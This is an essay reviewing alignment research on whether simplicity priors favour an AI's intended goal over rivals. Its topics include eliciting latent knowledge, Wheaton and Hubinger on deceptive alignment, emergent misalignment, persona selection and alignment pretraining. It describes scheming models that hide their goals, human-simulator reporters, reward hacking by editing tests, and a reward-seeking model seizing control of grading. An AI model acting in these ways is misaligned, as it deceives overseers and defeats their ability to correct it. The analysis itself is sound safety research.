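*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) tested whether a language of this kind predicts how hard a concept is for language models to learn. Wang and colleagues invented a word, "bnik", which stood for a different numerical concept in each test, and gave the model 20 examples of its use. A typical example said that there are 15 apples, that Alice has 10 of them, and that she has bnik of them. The model then had to say whether the word applied in a new case. They measured a concept's length by counting the operators in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" has one operator, while "between 5 and 10" has three, because it combines "more than 5" and "less than 10"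 with "and".

Wang and colleagues tested four models on 18 concepts of each length from one to five operators, with 1,000 questions per concept. As concepts got longer, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B. Across the five lengths, the correlation between length and average accuracy was between −0.85 and −0.96 for all four models, though for Qwen2-72B it fell just short of statistical significance. They note that people show a similar preference for logically simple concepts, as do small networks trained from scratch on such concepts.

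Wang and colleagues assumed one language and didn't compare it with others, so the experiment doesn't establish that these operators are the models' primitives. In a language where "between" is a primitive, "between 5 and 10" would have a length of one instead of three, and that language might predict the results better. The models also learned from a prompt, without any change to their weights, so different primitives could matter in fine-tuning.

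Someone could extend the method to goals by fine-tuning copies of a model on many concepts, including some about people's wishes, and recording how many examples each needs. The results would show whether "what the user wants" behaves like a primitive or a long formula. It would be harder to infer anything about situations the examples don't cover, because two concepts that agree on every example look equally easy to learn.

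### The direct translator and the human simulator

Even if a model has the right concept, it may be hard to pick out through training. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this difficulty with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the footage will think it is safe.

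To find out what the system knows, the developers train a reporter, an additional network that reads the system's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can only train it on cases where they believe they know the answer. Two kinds of reporter do well on these:

- A direct translator finds what the system knows about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and says that.

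The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the training data can't distinguish them and inductive bias decides between them. The human simulator may well be shorter. A capable system probably has a good model of human judgement already, so the simulator needs only a pointer to that model and one to the footage. The direct translator has to connect the system's knowledge to human concepts, and the more the system's concepts differ from ours, the longer this takes. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

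| Reporter | The system has our concept of where the diamond is | The system has no such concept |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 20 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Human simulator | 40 bits | 40 bits |

In the first case the direct translator is 20 bits shorter, and in the second the human simulator is 9,960 bits shorter. Natural abstraction is therefore the most obvious reply. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives it some support, because a diamond's location is a good candidate for a natural latent. Two photographs from different angles would each reveal it, for example. The reply is less convincing for a question like "Did this plan harm anyone?", where people disagree about what counts as harm.

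Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If the developers wrongly believe that the diamond is safe in one training example, the simulator predicts their answer and the translator contradicts it. If we allow a 1% chance that the translator's answer differs from the developers', each such mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the simulator by about 100, or nearly 7 bits. Four such mistakes would outweigh the translator's 20-bit advantage in the table.

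Developers could also favour reporters that compute quickly, since simulating a person's reasoning takes time. But the system may already have simulated that reasoning to predict people, and translating from concepts very different from human ones could also be slow.

The Jacobian lens reads a model's activations without training a reporter on human answers. As a direct translator should, it has revealed things that the model's output didn't, such as the model's recognition that search results contained a hidden attack on it. But the lens finds what a model is disposed to say, and a model trained on human text may be disposed to say what people would believe. To tell whether the lens shows what the model knows or what people would believe, researchers would need cases where the model knows better than any person, and another way to check the answer.

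### Would the internals be alien?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect the inner workings of advanced AI to be very different from those of a human mind. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they stress that developers train these systems by gradient descent instead of designing them, so nobody chooses how they work inside. They also argue that a system can learn to predict what people write without thinking as people do.

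Some evidence fits this view. Koepke and colleagues mention two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved alike but had different internal representations. They also found that even two networks that learn from human photographs and human captions organise the details differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers don't yet agree on what networks are supposed to be converging to.

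Supporters of natural abstraction can reply that unfamiliar machinery may still compute familiar concepts. A pocket calculator adds in binary, which few people do, but it computes the same sums we do. The linear maps between networks and the word-like directions that Gurnee and colleagues found suggest that much of a language model's knowledge is in a form people can recognise. However, these results come from current models, and a system that learned mostly from its own experience might be less likely to keep human concepts.

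A mismatch between a model's concept and the human one adds less to the description length if it follows a pattern. Suppose a model's concept of the user's intent gives the wrong answer in 10,000 out of a million situations. If the errors have no pattern, a correction has to list them, which takes about 81,000 bits. If they all occur when the user is flattered, and the model has a concept of flattery, the correction "except when the user is flattered" might take 20 or 30 bits. The experiments on representations measure how often networks agree, but a short correction is possible only if the cases where they disagree follow some pattern.

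Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI to know quite well what people mean. They worry more about what it would want, so they could accept much of the evidence for shared concepts and still expect its goals to be alien.

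## Is the intended goal shorter than its rivals for a pretrained model?

Nobody has shown that the intended goal is shorter than its rivals for a pretrained model. Pretraining on human text probably makes the intended goal short by giving the model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, but the same text makes several rival goals short too. The most relevant experiments measure how easily training produces good or bad behaviour, or how often models choose that behaviour. We can't use either measurement to calculate how many bits separate two goals.

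### Having a concept and pursuing it

Yudkowsky and Soares can expect an AI to understand people without sharing their aims because understanding a goal is different from having it. A historian can understand Napoleon's ambitions without wanting to conquer Europe. A model w may have the concept of the intended goal i, which would make K(i | w) small, but K(r | w) could be even smaller for some rival goal r. A simplicity prior favors the intended goal only if it is shorter than the rivals that do equally well in training.

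Carlsmith compares four kinds of goal that could earn the maximum reward in training:

- The specified goal, which is the one the developers are training for.
- A different goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in training, although the model isn't aiming at reward.
- Reward itself, within the current episode (one attempt at a task).
- A long-term goal that gives the model a reason to scheme.

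Human text supplies concepts for all four goals. It often discusses exams, bosses and scoreboards, so "get a high score" and "please the grader" should be easy to specify. It also contains many stories about rogue AIs, some of which hide their plans until they can act on them.

Suppose a model has 500,000 concepts, and pointing to any one of them takes 19 bits. Some goals might then have the following lengths.

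| Goal | Concepts to point to | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Please the grader | 1 | 19 bits |
| Play a rogue AI that hides its plans | 2 | 38 bits |
| Get gold coins, for all time | 2 | 38 bits |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 3 | 57 bits |
| Be a good assistant | 1 | 19 bits |

The last two rows could describe the same intended goal. If the model has to assemble it from three concepts, it is 38 bits longer than pleasing the grader, so the simplicity prior favors pleasing the grader by about 275 billion to one. The three-part goal would also need extra bits to settle conflicts, such as when an honest answer would help someone do harm. If the model already has a single concept of a good assistant that covers all this, the intended goal is as short as pleasing the grader and 19 bits shorter than either long-term goal.

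Making a goal long-term may also take fewer than 19 bits. In a code that gives common concepts shorter names, "for all time" would take only 5 bits if it applied to one goal in 32. A model might even treat goals as unlimited in time by default, and then short-term goals would need the extra bits.

Carlsmith adds that the specified goal needn't be as complicated as human values. Developers might train a model only to get gold coins within the episode. He also cites a suggestion by Hubinger and others that minimising next-token prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. If so, a schemer's goal would be little or no simpler than that one. But Carlsmith doesn't see why prediction error should be much simpler than reward.

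### Does pretraining make the intended goal easy to find?

David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that the intended goal is shorter than its rivals for a pretrained model. He assumes that developers pretrain a model on text and then use human feedback on many tasks to make it follow directions within ethical limits. In his account, a model can become a schemer only if it pursues goals in the world, cares about what happens beyond the current episode, understands what the developers want, and knows how training could change it. His argument depends on the order in which these four properties develop.

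Pretraining should teach a model about following directions and about ethics before it has any far-reaching goals. Fine-tuning then only has to point the model at concepts it already has, and the developers can describe what they want in the prompt. Wheaton sees no reason for training to build and maintain a separate goal when a good one is available. Suppose a model starts out trying to sound agreeable, and a user asks it to check a calculation that contains a mistake. To help the user, the model has to point out the mistake instead of agreeing. If graders reward the correction, training moves the model away from trying to sound agreeable.

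A flawed concept of what the developers want needn't be fatal. Suppose a model's goal is to do what it thinks they want, and it is wrong in some cases. The model can't tell its goal apart from theirs, so it has no reason to deceive them. When the flaw lowers its score, training improves the concept, and the goal improves with it. If the goal is instead to make paperclips, it is separate from the model's understanding of the developers, so training can improve that understanding without changing the goal.

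Wheaton also thinks long-term goals are hard to acquire by accident. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve performance on the current batch of examples. A slightly longer-term goal is still too short-term to make deception worthwhile, and it distracts the model from the task it is being scored on, so gradient descent should push against it. Developers may train for long-term goals on purpose, but Wheaton expects them to start with shorter tasks, which would give the model time to adopt the intended goal first.

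This argument is about what training can reach, so it could hold even if a schemer's goal were 50 bits shorter than the intended one. One weakness is that human text describes people who plan decades ahead, flatter their employers and conceal their intentions, and a model has to represent such people to predict what they write. Fine-tuning might then build a schemer from these existing representations, without lengthening a goal in small steps.

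The argument also depends on graders rewarding what the developers intend. If graders prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest admission of ignorance, the examples that separate the intended goal from pleasing the grader push the model towards pleasing the grader. Wheaton's argument doesn't cover models that pursue reward directly, so even if he is right about schemers, training may still produce a model that pursues reward instead of the intended goal. Developers may also change the target during training. If they train a model to refuse harmful requests and later train it to obey every request, the model may start the second stage with a goal it has reason to protect.

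### How hard is it to get the pointer right?

*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk Hubinger gave before Wheaton wrote his essay, contains an opposing case. Hubinger assumes here that the route of a training run matters. Early in training, a model picks up proxies, which are rough substitutes for what the developers want. For example, a model trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to go right instead.

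Hubinger expects the model's proxies and its understanding of the world to improve together, because improving only one of them brings diminishing returns. Eventually the model's understanding of what the developers want becomes more accurate than its proxies. Gradient descent can use this understanding either by replacing the proxies with a pointer to the model's concept of what the developers want, or by keeping the proxies and making them long-term, which produces a schemer.

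Hubinger thinks making the proxies long-term is easier than getting a pointer exactly right. A model scores worse each time its pointer is slightly wrong, for instance when it picks out whoever sits in a certain chair instead of the head of the company. A long-term goal doesn't need this precision. If Hubinger's duckling finds out that training rewards it for following its real mother, a schemer will start following her at once, while a duckling whose goal is a pointer to the first thing it saw won't change its behavior.

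Much of this disagreement is about how many readings of the pointer are plausible. If there are 1,024 equally likely readings and only one is right, specifying it takes ten bits. If pretraining has made the right reading the most natural one, with a probability of one quarter, specifying it takes two. Making a proxy long-term might take five bits, which is between the two. Wheaton's argument suggests that pretraining has made the number of bits needed to specify the right reading small, but neither he nor Hubinger estimates it.

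In a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Robert Kirk doubts that making a goal long-term is simple. The model first has to be able to represent the long term and plan for it. Some proxies also don't extend naturally to the long term. For example, "start finishing the task" is useful near the end of an episode, but it is unclear what it would mean as a goal for all time. A language model probably learns the concept of the long term from its training text, so only the objection about proxies applies fully to pretrained models.

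Kirk also questions whether the model's understanding would improve faster than its goals. If goals consist of concepts in the world model, then improving those concepts should improve the goals too. This resembles Wheaton's point about flawed concepts. The argument works if the model's goal already refers to what the developers want, but not if the goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level, because a better concept of "right" wouldn't make the model care about coins.

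Hubinger was less worried about language models than about other systems. He guessed that if models like GPT were the first path to transformative AI, there was about a 30% chance that some would be deceptively aligned. His guess for reinforcement learning in complex environments was 80%. He cautioned against taking these figures too seriously, but even the lower one is about thirty times Wheaton's upper limit.

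### Is "do what training rewards" a short goal?

Kirk's objection to the simplicity argument is that a schemer also needs a pointer to what training rewards. A schemer that wants gold coins, for example, has to plan to do well in training now to get more coins later, and it can't make that plan without representing what doing well means. Another model could use the same pointer as its goal, and that goal should then be about as short as the simplest schemer's.

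Hubinger replied that all the models need to know the facts about training, but that only the schemer can work out the pointer while it runs, and a model that is directly trying to do what training rewards needs the pointer in its weights. Kirk answered that this model's weights could contain only the long-term goal "do what the training process rewards", and that the model could work out what that involves in each situation as it runs, just as the schemer does. In the earlier example, with 19 bits for each concept, this goal might take 38 bits, the same as "get gold coins, for all time".

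After talking further with Hubinger, Kirk accepted his position for the case Hubinger had in mind, in which only simplicity matters. The model's weights might then contain little more than the laws of physics, and the model would work out everything else while running. Because the weights would contain no ready-made concept of training, a goal about training would need a full definition, while a goal like maximising hydrogen would need only some physics.

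Unlike this imagined model, a pretrained transformer has many concepts in its weights. If its training text included papers on machine learning, reward is probably one of them. For the models that developers actually fine-tune, Kirk's original objection therefore seems stronger than his concession.

A short pointer to what training rewards doesn't make the intended goal any shorter, because graders make mistakes and so what training rewards differs from what was intended. The pointer removes some of the schemer's advantage by adding another short rival to the intended goal. A model that wants to do what training rewards over the long term might even have a reason to take control of the grading.

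### What does emergent misalignment show about length?

A model fine-tuned on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour may start to behave badly in many other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. As Li, Dai and colleagues recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Turner and colleagues later produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, and Woodruff did so with unpopular tastes in art and music.

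These experiments bear on description length because at least two rules fit the training data. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give harmful answers in general, or to give harmful answers about medicine and good answers about everything else. In a language with concepts for harm and for medicine, the general rule is shorter because it needs no exception. The models often behave more as the general rule would predict, which is what we would expect if training favors rules that are short in such a language. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment.

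Some meanings of "easier" are related to length. One solution is more efficient than another if it fits the data equally well with a smaller change to the weights. If a code uses bits in proportion to the square of each weight's change, as a Gaussian prior implies, halving every change cuts this part of the description to a quarter of its length. A solution is more stable if it still works after someone adds random noise to the weights. If it can tolerate twice as much noise, each number needs one bit less precision. Efficiency and stability can therefore both shorten the description of the change, although its length would still be that of a behaviour rather than a goal.

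*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single rank-one adapter can cause emergent misalignment. For one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter takes about 131,000 bits at 16 bits per number. This is a rough upper limit on the bits needed for a broad change in behaviour, but we can't infer from it whether the narrow rule or the intended goal would take more.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to look for narrower solutions. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data at least as well while keeping the model better aligned on other questions. This is evidence about how easily the narrow solution is learned. That solution may be longer, or it may be short but rarely reached by gradient descent, as in the parity experiment.

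### How broad is the misbehaviour?

The learned rule may be more complex than the label "give harmful answers" suggests. Li and colleagues tested whether misbehaviour depends on how similar a question is to the training data. They chose 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training prompts. Then they fine-tuned models on the bad data and had another language model score how evil the answers were, from 0 to 100.

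Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less evil the further the prompt was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73. In the original models the correlation was only −0.07. These correlations may overstate how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. The scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60).

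Even so, a model that had simply adopted the rule "be evil" shouldn't show such a strong pattern. A full description of what the model actually learned has to include how the behaviour fades with distance, which takes more bits than the two-word rule alone.

The format of the training data also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, in which a function took facts about a patient and returned the same advice. They also turned insecure code into answers to requests for advice. These changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The lesson in the data stayed much the same, so the number of bits needed to state it in English can't explain the difference.

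It seems unlikely that models trained on different kinds of bad data share a single component that makes "harm" their goal. Other researchers had suggested that all such data strengthen one general direction for misalignment in a model's activations. Li and colleagues measured the similarity of these directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In the model Olmo, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

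Some reported effects may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on response length. With lengths equalised, researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. These problems make it risky to infer from such rates which goal is simpler.

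### Personas and inoculation prompts

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model adopts a different character. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic develop one such account, called persona selection. Pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters, since people of all kinds wrote the text it learned to predict. Fine-tuning then makes some of these characters more likely. Someone who knowingly gives dangerous medical advice is probably unpleasant in other ways too, so training on such advice favours characters who behave badly in general.

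Suppose a malicious assistant starts out 10 bits longer than a conscientious one, and that the conscientious assistant writes insecure code without a warning in 1% of cases while the malicious one does so in 50%. Each example of such code then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, which is worth about 5.6 bits, so two examples outweigh its 10-bit disadvantage.

On these numbers, the malicious character is more probable despite being longer, because it fits the data better. Emergent misalignment therefore isn't evidence that malicious goals are shorter than the intended one. It is better evidence about the relative lengths of rules that fit the data equally well. For example, a character who is conscientious about everything except code would fit as well as the malicious one. If that exception takes 20 bits, this character is 10 bits longer than the malicious one, and the odds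 are 1,024 to 1 against it.

Developers can use the same reasoning to stop the misbehaviour from spreading. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or explains it. If the prompt asks for insecure code to use in a security course, for example, a conscientious assistant would write it too, so the examples no longer favour the malicious character. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as one of the best current defences against emergent misalignment. Its success fits the persona account, but researchers judge that success by how often models misbehave after training, which doesn't measure the length of any character's goals.

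Li and colleagues dispute that account. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, the evilness of its answers didn't depend on how far the question was from any training data, but after fine-tuning it did. This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil persona. A partial change is still possible, since a model could play a character more strongly in situations that resemble those where it learned the role.

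Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by changing a program's tests so that they pass. Tice and colleagues cite the study as evidence that emergent misalignment can occur in realistic training. Here too, when cheating earns a higher score, the intended goal, "do what the user means", fits the rewarded behaviour worse than its rival, "get a high score". The model could therefore learn the rival even if it were the longer goal. The study is about how often misbehaviour follows such training, and neither it nor the 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions measure the length of any goal.

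### Can text about AI change which goal comes first?

If models learn their characters from text, stories and articles about AI might affect how they behave when told they are AIs. Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what their training data contained about AI.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary data and another on data filtered with a list of blocked terms to remove most of the text about AI. They trained the other two on ordinary data plus invented documents, such as news articles, papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and AIs behaving well for the other.

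The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had written documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and kept the rest to see whether any effect would generalise.

| Training data about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
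|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The effect of documents about badly behaved AIs was small and didn't carry over.

These rates don't measure how many bits it would take to give a model a goal. In the scenarios with matching documents, the odds in favour of the aligned choice rose from about 1.2:1 to about 10:1, a change of about 3 bits. But this is an average over many separate choices between two written answers, and a model could choose the aligned answer for many reasons. For example, it might have learned what people expect an AI to say, or it might be playing a schemer that knows it should give that answer.

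Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose pretraining included documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. The effects of pretraining can therefore last through some later training. Developers may not need to add the documents early. Without the prompt, a fine-tuned model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time when the documents were added only in the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as much invented text, and 13.2% of the time when they appeared throughout.

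Before fine-tuning, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs made the most misaligned choices of the four. Unexpectedly, after fine-tuning it made fewer than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, giving a model a clear concept of a rogue AI could shorten the descriptions of both "play a rogue AI" and "don't play a rogue AI".

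These models are small by current standards. The researchers also trained only one of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Fine-tuning didn't include the reinforcement learning that developers use to train reasoning models. In a separate test, extra documents about aligned AIs didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment.
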